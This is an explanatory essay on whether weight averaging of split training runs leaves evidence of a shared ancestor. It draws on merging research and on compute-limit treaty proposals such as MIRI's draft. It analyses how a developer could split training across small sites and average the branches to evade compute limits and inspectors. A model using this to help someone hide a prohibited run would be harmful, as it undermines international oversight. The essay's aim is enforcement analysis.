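# Does merging models by weight averaging leave a detectable shared ancestor?

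## Split training runs and what an inspector would look for

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights, fixed by a random number seed, and adjusts them in small steps. At each step the computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures its error (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how improbable the model rated the actual next token, on average, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and training them takes thousands of specialised chips.

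Developers save checkpoints during training. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one moment, and it is a complete model that a developer can run, publish, or load onto other machines to continue training. If two teams load the same partly trained checkpoint and continue training it on different data, without contact, the two resulting models are branches and the checkpoint is their shared ancestor.

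Weight averaging combines several branches into one model by setting each of its weights to the mean of the corresponding weights in the branches. With two branches, a weight that is 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3. The developer can use a weighted mean to give some branches more influence than others. The new model is the same size as a single branch, and the averaging takes little compute. For eight branches of 100 billion weights each, it takes just under a trillion arithmetic operations, about a trillionth of what it takes to train a large model.

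Two branches of one partly trained checkpoint usually average into a working model, but two networks that began from different random weights usually average into something close to useless, even when each performs well alone. This matters for proposed international agreements on AI because a developer might split a large training effort into pieces, each too small to attract attention, and average the results. If the pieces need a common ancestor, governments could require developers to declare it, and inspectors could look for signs of it.

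### Limits on compute and on clusters

Many proposals for such agreements limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each operation is one FLOP. A standard estimate for language models is six FLOP per weight per token of training text, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do. Since nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it,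 they limit the number of operations, which is relatively easy to define and measure. The draft, with an amendment that MIRI made in 2026, contains these limits:

| Object of the limit | Level | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model (post-training) | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibition |
| Any training run, including pre-training from scratch | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |
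| Cluster of chips, by speed | 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring |
| Cluster of chips, by memory (added in 2026) | 1,280 GB | Registration and monitoring |

One H100-equivalent is the speed of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, 990 trillion half-precision operations a second. Sixteen H100s are roughly the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft. The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute, and some 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP. The drafters chose a low figure partly as a buffer, because better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year.

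The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that, on optimistic but realistic assumptions, a single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach the threshold for monitoring, 10²² FLOP, and two years to reach the threshold for a ban, 10²⁴ FLOP. If someone could pool ten such clusters without losing efficiency, the two years would shrink to about ten weeks.

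Inspectors also have to find the clusters. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals, four of which cap training compute at values between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. They concluded that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the forbidden activity fits into smaller sites. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out in satellite images because of its cooling plant. At 1,000, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, the installation fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to spot smaller sites. Even so, the MIRI draft would require the registration of clusters about 600 times smaller than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

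### Sites that each stay below the limit

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer can divide a training run among several cloud providers to keep every segment under the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split large deposits into small ones so that banks don't have to report them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this tactic "compute structuring". They suggest that monitors might notice it from how much data a pool of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses, though this would be hard unless cloud providers shared information with one another.

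Communication used to be the main obstacle to splitting a training run across sites. Chips that train one model together normally exchange data constantly over very fast links, so in practice they had to be in one building. With newer methods, each site trains alone and the sites average their results at intervals. This cuts traffic, often by as much as a factor of 500, according to Kryś and colleagues. Start-ups have used these methods to train models with about 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents.

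Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator of this kind of training and fitted it to published experiments to test whether a well-funded developer could exceed limits on training compute while keeping every site below the MIRI draft's registration limit. In the simulations, the developer could exceed the draft's own ceiling this way, as well as the higher thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP) and California's SB 53 (10²⁶ FLOP). The results at the top of that range are extrapolations, because the largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and the simulator's main efficiency terms come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The conclusion about the MIRI ceiling depends much less on extrapolation in scale, because that ceiling is only about twice the size of the largest published run.

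Rahman also points out in the introduction that a regulator who has identified one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger operation, a difficulty that better detection would not remove.

The MIRI draft covered split training from the start. It treated chips as one cluster if they were "networked to perform workloads together", and it forbade owners to use small unregistered stocks of chips for prohibited training. It also restricted research into training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the ban on split training was hard to enforce, because an operator whose site was discovered could deny doing anything prohibited. A room with sixteen H100s is lawful on its own and becomes part of a violation only through its connection to other rooms.

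MIRI responded by amending the definition of a cluster. The new text also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The weights have to fit into that memory during training, so the amendment limits the size of model that one unregistered site can handle by itself. MIRI estimates that an evader would now need five times as many sites, which would mean more purchases and more technicians who might talk. Rahman recommends the memory limit together with chip registers, whistleblower programmes and short-notice inspections, but says it does not make evasion impossible.

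Rahman also expects that searching one site can produce evidence that exposes the others. The most obvious evidence would be invoices and network logs, but there may be little of either if the sites are branches in the strict sense, since branches have no contact between receiving the ancestor and being merged. Inspectors are more likely to find weights, because a site has to store the model it trains. The MIRI draft lets inspectors request checkpoints from declared runs above 10²² FLOP. It also requires the developer to report the code, data and expected compute in advance, but its list of compulsory items does not include the checkpoint from which a run starts.

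### A worked example with a limit of 100 units

Suppose an agreement limits each model to 100 units of training compute. A developer trains a checkpoint for 30 units, copies it to eight sites, trains each copy for another 15 units, and averages the eight branches into one model. This uses 30 + 8 × 15 = 150 units in total, 50% more than the agreement allows.

An inspector who finds one branch and reconstructs its history perfectly will count 30 units for the ancestor and 15 for the branch, or 45 in total. The other seven sites would each give the same figure, so completely honest records from any one site would show a developer well within the limit. The inspector can find the true total only with evidence that links the branches to each other. Linking k branches to the same ancestor accounts for 30 + 15k units, so two branches come to 60, four come to 90, and it takes five, at 105, to establish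 a breach. Adding up the eight separate histories would give 8 × 45 = 360 units, which is too high because it counts the ancestor eight times.

The result also depends heavily on when the branches split. If the ancestor takes 44 units and each of eight branches adds 1, every branch's own history is 45 units and the total is a harmless 52. If the ancestor takes 5 units and each branch adds 40, the total is 325, but an inspector at any one site would still see 45. A developer who can split early and still average the branches successfully can therefore hide much more than one who has to split late.

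The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* already include a rule for this addition. When a company makes a model by merging or averaging weights, it should count the compute that went into all the combined weights towards the model's cumulative total under the AI Act. The example then comes to 150 units. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights, but the definition includes no rule for counting several runs whose products somebody later averages, which one more sentence could fix. Such a rule only helps, however, if the inspector knows which models went into the merge, and the developer may be the only party who does.

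The 150 units measure effort, and the merged model need not be as good as one trained in a single run of 150 units. Branches drift apart as they train. Rahman describes two copies of a model descending into parallel valleys of low loss, with a hill between them where averaging may put the merged model. In Rahman's simulations, in which the sites average repeatedly during training, this divergence was usually the largest source of waste, and it left between 15 and 90 per cent of the compute effective. Branches that are averaged only once, at the end, could well fare worse. If the developer in the example lost half the effort to divergence, the merged model would be only as able as one from a run of 75 units. That is under the limit, although the Commission's way of counting would put the model over it, and still well ahead of any single branch. If the loss were 80 per cent, the merged model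 would be equivalent to a run of 30 units, and the developer would have done better to keep a single branch.

Whether a shared ancestor helps an inspector depends on two questions. The first is whether it can link the branches of a split training run, so that weights from separate sites, or a declaration inspectors can check, would show that the branches belong to one effort. The second is whether a developer can do without a shared ancestor, either by making independently trained models suitable for averaging or by combining them in some other way. Answering both starts with why averaging needs a common ancestor.

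## Why averaging fails without a shared ancestor

A model with a million weights can be represented as a point in a million-dimensional space. The average of two models is the point halfway along the straight line between them, and a weighted average is another point on that line. Training lowers the loss at the two ends, but neither training run visited the points in between, so an average works only if the loss happens to stay low along the line.

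### The loss barrier

The usual measure of this is the loss barrier. Let A and B be the weights of two models with the same architecture (the same layers, of the same sizes), and let L be the loss. For any t between 0 and 1, t·A + (1 − t)·B is a weighted average of the two models. The loss barrier is the loss of the worst such average, minus the mean loss of the two ends:

barrier(A, B) = max over t in [0, 1] of L(t·A + (1 − t)·B) − ½ · (L(A) + L(B))

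If models A and B each have a loss of 2.0 and their worst weighted average has a loss of 5.0, the barrier between them is 3.0. The worst point is usually near the middle, as Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP*, so an equal average falls close to it. Two models with almost no barrier between them are called linearly connected.

The formula suits models of about equal loss. If A has a loss of 2.0 and B a loss of 3.0, it gives a barrier of at least 0.5 even when the loss rises steadily from A to B. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by subtracting the correspondingly weighted average of the two losses at each point, which gives the same result when the two losses are equal. The barrier can't fall below zero, because the line between the models includes the models themselves. A barrier of zero therefore means that averaging does no harm, and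 any benefit has to be measured separately.

### Two hidden units in a different order

A very small network shows how two perfect models can have a useless average. It takes one number, x, and has two hidden units, which do the calculations between input and output. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The output is the sum of what the two units pass on.

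Network A computes the absolute value of x. Its first unit has weight 1 and its second has weight −1. If x is 3, the units pass on 3 and 0, and the output is 3. If x is −3, they pass on 0 and 3, and the output is again 3. Network B is a copy of A with the two units swapped, so it computes the same function.

| Network | Weight of unit 1 | Weight of unit 2 | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
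| A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B (units swapped) | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gives 0 for every input. If the loss is the squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, A and B both have a loss of zero. A weighted average of them outputs |2t − 1| times the correct answer, so its loss is (1 − |2t − 1|)². This is 0.04 at t = 0.9, 0.25 at t = 0.75 and 1 at t = 0.5, so the barrier is 1.

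The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of units. Two units have 2 possible orders, ten have 3,628,800, and layers in large models have thousands of units. The random starting weights largely determine which unit ends up performing which function, so two runs that start from different random weights are extremely unlikely to arrive at the same order.

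In the toy case, a developer who noticed the swap could swap the units back. Matching methods attempt the same repair on real networks. But two runs that begin from the same random weights start with their units in the same order, so repair might seem unnecessary.

### Splitting a training run at different moments

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this on five image classifiers. Their procedure was:

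1. Start a network from random weights and train it for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same images, but in a different random order and with different random alterations to the images.
4. Measure the barrier between the two finished networks at 30 evenly spaced points on the line.
5. Repeat with other values of k.

They applied the barrier formula to the classification error, instead of the loss. The classification error is the percentage of images a network mislabels. They treated a barrier under two percentage points as no barrier, and averaged each result over nine pairs of networks. The table gives the value of k at which the barrier on test images disappeared. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

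| Network | Training images | k | Share of training | Error at step k | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0 | 0% | Untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 steps | 1.5% | About 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,000 steps | 3% | About 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | Epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
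| ResNet-50 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | Epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

When k was zero, the two copies started from identical random weights and differed only in the order in which they saw the same images. LeNet, which had the smallest task, still averaged well, with less than one extra percentage point of error. For the other four networks, averaging raised the error to the level of random guessing.

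A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which alone could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues checked this with VGG-16 and ResNet-20 by giving the copies a full-length training run after the split, whatever the value of k. This did not visibly change the barriers, so the result in these networks depended on the copies' shared training rather than the length of the branches.

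A weight-by-weight comparison of two successful branches would show large differences, even though they can be averaged without loss of accuracy. When the branches split, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 were still closer to their random starting weights than to their final ones. The distance between the finished branches was more than half the distance a network moves over its whole training.

The shares of training in the table depend on which images are used to measure the barrier. On training images instead of test images, the barrier for ResNet-50 disappeared later, and the one for Inception-v3 never disappeared within the range that Frankle and colleagues tried. All five networks are also small image classifiers by today's standards. Still, the shares suggest how early the developer with eight sites could split training into branches. If sharing a fifth of each branch's 45-unit history were enough,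 the total would be 297 units instead of 150. At 3 per cent, it would be about 351.

### Why the same random starting weights are not enough

The result for k = 0 distinguishes sharing random starting weights from sharing an ancestor, which is already partly trained. Anyone can recreate the random starting weights from the random number seed and the code that uses it. Except in very small networks, plain averaging works only when the models share an ancestor.

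Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found the same contrast with chest X-rays, photographs and drawings. They trained some image classifiers from random weights and fine-tuned others from an already trained general-purpose model. Barriers separated the networks trained from scratch, even those that began from the same random weights, but not the networks fine-tuned from the same trained model. On the photographs and drawings, two fine-tuned networks were also about a quarter as far apart as two trained from scratch.

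Inspectors would therefore learn little from a declaration of random number seeds about which models a developer could average. Even if they proved that two large models began from the same random weights, the average might not work, because that depends on how long the two runs stayed identical afterwards.

Kwok and colleagues measured how small a difference is enough to separate two training runs. Frankle and colleagues had let the order of the data vary after the split, so each step pushed their copies in different directions. Kwok and colleagues removed all of this randomness by training two copies of ResNet-20 on the same images in the same order, with computations that repeat exactly. After confirming that this produced identical copies, they changed one copy slightly at a single point in training and let both continue.

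At the start of training, a tiny change to one weight out of roughly a million was enough to produce a barrier at the end. The change was much smaller than the rounding differences that arise when ordinary chips run the same calculation twice. When made 0.5% of the way through training, the same changes produced much smaller barriers. From the halfway point on, only a very large change, a tenth of the size of the starting weights, produced a barrier.

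Two sites that run the same early training from the same seed may therefore end up with different weights because of their hardware alone. But if the developer makes the computation exactly repeatable, each site can recompute the ancestor from the seed, the code and the list of training data. No checkpoint would need to be copied between the sites, although each would have to run the early training itself. For the purposes of averaging, the branches would still have a shared ancestor. A duty to declare only checkpoints copied between sites would miss this case.

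Kwok and colleagues also tried to line up the hidden units of the separated copies, but this did not lower the barriers at all. They could not rule out that a better matching method would work, but thought this unlikely because the same method helps somewhat with networks that started from different random weights. The swapped units in the toy example are only part of the explanation. Runs that separate early also seem to learn different ways of doing the task, and reordering the units does not remove that difference.

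Kwok and colleagues shrank the barriers from changes at the very start of training by raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) more gradually at the beginning, and by using a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but a barrier remained. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on the effect of larger batches.

Further training is unlikely to reunite two runs that have separated. Researchers can usually find a curved path of low loss between two trained networks, even if they started from different random weights, but this doesn't help averaging, because an average lies on the straight line between them. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) placed networks partway along such paths and trained them further, while forcing them to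 stay on the path. The networks moved back towards the nearer end, in places even when this slightly raised the loss. The low-loss valley is narrower in the middle of the path than at its ends, and the random noise in training pushes a network towards the wider parts. When Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the splitting experiment, they still found this narrowing between runs that had split too late to have a loss barrier between them.

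### When branches of one ancestor still fail to average

A shared ancestor does not guarantee success, and the training settings after the split are one reason. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, combined three of these settings into one number, the effective noise scale, which expresses how much randomness training adds to a network's path:

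noise scale = learning rate ÷ (batch size × (1 − momentum))

The batch size is the number of examples per step, and momentum is the share of each step's movement that carries over into the next. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the noise scale unchanged. Raising momentum from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the noise scale by ten.

Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, saved checkpoints along the way, trained two branches from each checkpoint and averaged the branches. With little training noise, the average was hardly better than a single branch. More noise increased the gain up to a point and then reduced it, and merging failed at very high learning rates. A learning rate of 0.2 gave a median accuracy gain of 1.2 percentage points, against 0.2 points for a learning rate of 0.01, although the single models were about equally accurate. These were easy conditions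 for merging, because the branches ran for only 30 epochs after as many as 2,000 epochs of shared training. A higher learning rate also made averaging more useful for the paper's small language model, which was trained on children's stories.

Branches also tend to merge better when they are trained with similar settings. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one image model on two sets of satellite pictures and merged the results. Pairs with similar, moderately high learning rates merged best, and models trained at the highest rate merged worst with the others. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that very different learning rates can leave a barrier between fine-tuned models. It cites Frankle and colleagues for this, but they used the same settings for both copies, so the satellite experiment is better evidence. A developer planning to average branches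 from many sites has good reason to fix their settings in advance, and that plan may leave written records.

Barriers can appear even when the settings are the same. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 100 models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every model started from the same checkpoint of BERT, an early Google language model. The models fell into two groups, the smaller with 12 members. Models within each group were mostly linearly connected, but large barriers separated the two groups.

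The two groups separated by the barrier were almost equally good on ordinary test sentences, with average accuracies of 84.4 and 83.9 per cent, but they solved the task differently. On trick questions in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but does not follow from it, the larger group answered 30 per cent correctly and the smaller group 10 per cent, because the smaller group's models relied more heavily on shared words.

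It is less clear how far this carries over to a split training run. Juneja and colleagues found similar groups in a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning, but in a third, judging grammar, a single model out of 48 accounted for all the substantial barriers. Models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained for longer, formed no clear groups, though the barriers between them were about as large. In the first two tasks, the branches also differed slightly at the split. Each received a new final layer with its own random weights, which branches that continue to predict the next token do not need. When Juneja and colleagues trained this layer alone before the rest, the barriers shrank considerably.

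The new layer can't be the whole explanation. Kwok and colleagues gave both copies of a BERT model the same final layer and the same data order, and a small change early in fine-tuning still produced barriers. In two of their five language tasks, the barriers were largest when fine-tuning began from the last checkpoint, after two million steps of pre-training, and smaller from checkpoints at 20,000 and 200,000 steps. They saw a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, on school mathematics. So more shared training does not always make averaging safer when the branches move on to a new task. It did make averaging safer in the image experiments of Frankle and colleagues, but there the branches continued with the task they had started. A split pre-training run is closer to those image experiments.

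### Neither strictly necessary nor sufficient

Plain averaging requires a shared ancestor in practice for all but very small networks, unless the developer can rewrite the weights first. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists two situations in which researchers commonly find linearly connected models: the models shared the early part of their training, or somebody matched their weights afterwards. Even after matching, Kiss and colleagues found large barriers in ResNet-20 at its normal width and at twice that width. But *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies newer matching methods to independently trained language models, so people drafting an agreement can't assume that the requirement will always hold.

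A shared ancestor doesn't guarantee that averaging will work either. Averaging is likely to work if the branches split after the unstable early phase of training, continue with the same kind of training, and use similar settings with a moderate amount of noise. The outcome is much less predictable once the branches specialise. *Will it Merge?* (2026) reports a wide range of outcomes among models fine-tuned from the same base, and the best predictor was how much the base model had already learned about the material. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that success depends on the merging method and on the other model's task. An inspector with a single branch therefore can't tell from its weights alone whether it would merge well.

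If the inspector has two large models with no trained ancestor in common, the developer can't have been planning to average them as they stand. If the models do share a trained ancestor, averaging might work, and the inspector can test this by computing the average and measuring its loss.

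## How much training must be shared, and how far branches can run

A developer hiding a large training effort in small pieces would prefer a small shared ancestor and long branches. Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers could be split after a fifth of their training or less. One research group tested the timing more directly in language models by building a training method around the split and varying when it happened.

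### Branch-train-merge

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained language models whose branches each specialise in one kind of text, such as court opinions or computer code. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Seed phase: train one model on a mixture of texts. Its last checkpoint becomes the shared ancestor.
2. Branch: copy the ancestor once for each kind of text.
3. Train: continue each copy on its own kind of text, without contact between the copies.
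4. Merge: either average the weights of the branches, or keep all of them and run them as an ensemble, which mixes the probabilities they give to the next token.
5. Repeat: to cover further kinds of text, start new branches from weighted averages of the existing ones and go back to step 3.

The main experiments used eight branches and the same total compute as one ordinary training run. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the ancestor trained on 128 chips for half of the 12,000 steps. Each branch then trained on 16 chips for the other half. The ancestor therefore took 50% of the compute and each branch about 6%. The MIRI draft requires registration at 16 H100s, although the chips in this experiment were older and much slower.

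The table gives the results on the eight kinds of text used in training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 14 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Weights per model | Ordinary training | Equal average | Weighted average | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 19.9 | 47.4 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 19.9 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
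| 750 million | 14.7 | 19.0 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.2 | 18.0 | 13.4 | 13.0 |

The weighted average beat ordinary training at every size, but it is a different model for each kind of text, because Li and colleagues set its weighting by estimating how likely the text was to belong to each branch's speciality. Much of the benefit came from picking the right specialist, since the best single branch already reached a perplexity of 13.8 at the largest size. The equal average is the relevant result for a developer who wants one general-purpose model, and it was worse than ordinary training at every size. It also did worse on eight kinds of text that no branch had trained on, with a perplexity of 19.5 against 18.4 at the largest size.

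Step 5 produces more complicated family trees, because later branches descend from averages of earlier ones and so have many parents. Li and colleagues ran the cycle four times and ended with 64 branches, all of which go back to the same seed phase. Each branch had 350 million weights and was trained on four chips. As an ensemble, the 64 branches roughly matched an ordinary model of 1.3 billion weights that took 2.4 times as many chip-hours to train.

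### Seed phases of different lengths

To test how much the seed phase matters, Li and colleagues kept total compute fixed and varied the share used to train the ancestor. They did this with averaged models of two sizes, 125 million and 350 million weights, and started every run from the same random weights.

Without a seed phase, the averaged model had a perplexity in the thousands, even though the branches started from identical random weights. Ordinary training gave about 20, and guessing uniformly from the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give about 50,000. Frankle and colleagues had also found that identical starting weights were not enough for most of their image classifiers. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar contrast in newer language models. Averages of separately pre-trained models scored close to random on benchmarks, but averages slightly beat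 ensembles when the models had continued from existing pre-training.

Averaging worked best when the seed phase took about 60% to 70% of total compute. The requirement was looser for the kinds of text the branches had trained on. On unfamiliar text, the smaller model needed a seed phase of about 60%, while about 40% was enough for the larger one. Perplexity changed little over a wide range around the best value, so a developer willing to accept a somewhat worse model could split the branches earlier.

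Ensembles of the same kind of branches hardly depend on the seed phase. At 1.3 billion weights, an ensemble had an average perplexity over familiar and unfamiliar text of 15.6 without a seed phase and 14.6 with a seed phase of 50%, compared with 16.3 for ordinary training. At the sizes where Li and colleagues tried many shares, anything between 20% and 80% gave nearly the same result. An ensemble combines probabilities, and the probability of the next token being "the" means the same thing in every model, whichever hidden units helped to produce it. Averaging combines the hidden units, so it fails if they don't correspond.

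For ensembles, the ancestor's training data also mattered little. Even an ancestor trained only on JavaScript code led to a slightly better ensemble than ordinary training did. The ancestor's data may matter more for weight averaging, judging by an experiment with models that process both pictures and text.

Sung, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Multimodal Model Merging*, trained one 12-layer network for images, another for language, and two further layers to combine the two. They then averaged these parts into a single 12-layer network. All of the parts started from BEiT, a model trained only on images. The researchers always trained for 200,000 steps in total, split between a seed phase on captioned pictures and the separate training that followed. They then fine-tuned each averaged model on the test tasks.

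| Model | Questions about images | Finding the caption for an image | Finding the image for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained throughout | 73.9 | 83.9 | 72.2 |
| Average, no seed phase | 70.9 | 77.4 | 65.4 |
| Average, seed phase of 100,000 steps | 73.6 | 83.6 | 71.8 |

The best seed phase took half of the steps, close to the 60 to 70 per cent in the language experiments. Shorter seed phases made the average worse, and longer ones left the separate networks too little time to specialise. The row without a seed phase is more surprising, because those networks still shared a trained ancestor, BEiT. It had never been trained on text, and Sung and colleagues suspect that the language network moved too far from it.

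However, when Sung and colleagues fine-tuned the ancestor itself, without the separate training, it scored 73.4, 83.3 and 70.8 on the three tasks. The second 100,000 steps had therefore added less than one point on each. An average can work well mainly because the ancestor was already good, in which case the compute used to train the branches has improved the model very little.

Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, tested a much earlier split. The ancestor was a checkpoint of Pythia, an open language model with 410 million weights, saved 7% of the way through pre-training. Three branches continued from it on code, science and fiction, each for 2,000 steps, or about 8 million tokens. Over the three subjects, the ancestor had a loss of 2.65, the best branch 2.40 and the equal average of the branches 2.49. A single model trained on all three subjects with the same total compute reached 2.23. The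 average improved on the ancestor by about two fifths as much as joint training did, but it was worse than the best branch. Since the branches were so short, their different subjects are a likelier reason for this than how far their weights had moved.

### What averaging does to long branches

Write each branch as the ancestor plus a change. The average of k branches is then the ancestor plus the mean of the k changes:

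average = ancestor + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change k) ÷ k

Averaging keeps a change at full strength if all the branches made it, but at one eighth of its strength if only one of eight did. Branches that learn the same things can therefore train separately for a long time and still average well, while averaging branches that learn different things weakens what each one learned.

The longest branches come from *Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), by a group at the Chinese company Ant. The researchers took a pre-trained language model with 7.9 billion weights, of which 1.3 billion are active for any one token, and trained several branches from it for 600 billion tokens each. The branches all used the same mixture of data but differed in the order of the data or in settings such as the learning rate. The researchers accepted a branch only if its training loss stayed within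 1% of the standard run's.

Averaging checkpoints from several branches worked about as well as averaging checkpoints from a single branch trained on the same total number of tokens. The best single-branch average scored 68.55 on a broad set of benchmarks. With the tokens split across several branches, averaging only the final checkpoints scored 68.43, and averaging the best few checkpoints from each branch scored 68.72.

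It also gained little. Three full branches, with three times the compute, reached 68.96, and five reached 69.08. Huang and colleagues chose this stage of training because a single run had stopped improving by then, so they counted even a small gain from extra compute as a success. But 0.4 points for three times the compute is a poor result for a developer who wants the benefit of a much larger training run. Earlier in training, when a longer run still helps a lot, shortening each branch would hurt performance more.

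Branches trained on different tasks reach their limit sooner. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights on five subjects, including mathematics and code. They found the step at which each branch's loss on unseen examples was lowest. They saved checkpoints from a quarter of that number of steps to five times it, and merged the five branches at each stage.

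Equal-weight averaging worked best when each branch had trained for only 25 to 75 per cent of its optimal training length. By five times that length, the averaged models had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy, and up to 45 points in a single subject. More selective methods worked with longer training. TIES, which discards the smallest changes and resolves conflicts where branches moved a weight in opposite directions, did best when the branches had trained well past their optimal length, by a factor of three to five for the largest model.

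These limits don't translate directly to pre-training. Each subject had only 10,000 training examples, so a branch trained to five times its optimum had been memorising the same material, whereas pre-training mostly uses new text. Kozodoi and colleagues also trained only low-rank adapters, small add-on matrices that leave the original weights untouched, and they think this kept the branches close to the ancestor. The loss barrier between branches rose with training but stayed below 0.35, so a moderate barrier accompanied a large loss of accuracy.

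### Averages compared with joint training

*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (Choi and Kim, 2026) shows most clearly the difference between a low barrier and a useful average. Its method, MERIT, fine-tunes a model on a large collection of tasks without contact between sites. MERIT first measures which tasks pull the ancestor's weights in conflicting directions and puts conflicting tasks into different branches. It then trains the branches separately and averages them once at the end.

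Eight such branches of Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-text model with 3 billion weights, were trained on 136 tasks. The averaged model scored 57.0 across eight benchmarks, compared with 54.3 for joint training on the same number of tokens and 53.7 for the ancestor. A random split into eight branches scored 54.5, so nearly all of the advantage came from how the split was chosen. With 7 billion weights and 1.6 million examples, the lead over joint training shrank to about half a point.

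The training loss tells a different story. Choi and Kim measured it on the full collection of tasks for a version with four branches:

| Passes through the data | Loss after joint training | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.33 |

Joint training kept lowering the loss, but the averaged model hardly improved after the first half pass and was worse after six passes. Yet the barrier between the branches was exactly zero on every line that Choi and Kim checked. The averaged model was no worse than the individual branches, but it didn't add together what they had learned. It had moved only 35 to 40 per cent as far from the ancestor as the jointly trained model, as would be expected if averaging dilutes each branch's changes.

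Staying close to the ancestor explains part of the good benchmark scores. Joint training made the model's answers to open-ended questions about images short and generic, and its score on one such benchmark fell from 53.2 to 41.9. The model averaged from eight branches scored 52.0. That benchmark accounts for almost half of MERIT's lead. Staying close to the ancestor helps when fine-tuning a model that is already good, but it would be a handicap in pre-training, where the model still has nearly everything to learn.

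A developer can also prepare branches for averaging while they train. *SMAT* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by simulating a merge at every fourth training step. It shrinks the changes to the branch's weights since the ancestor by a random factor, deletes about half of them in most layers and doubles the rest, and adds random noise in place of the other branches' changes. It then adjusts the branch so that it performs well when altered this way. The method requires no information about the other branches and makes training less than 2% longer.

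Preparation raised the score of an equal average of seven Llama 3.1 branches, each with 8 billion weights, from 55.4 to 58.0 points. The branches themselves averaged 61.2, each on its own task, so merging still lost 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. For a model with 1 billion weights, the merged score improved by a similar amount, but the loss from merging stayed at about 14 points. Preparation therefore improves the merged model, but averaging still dilutes what each branch learned. Gu and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and nobody knows how well the method would work on branches that take up most of a model's pre-training.

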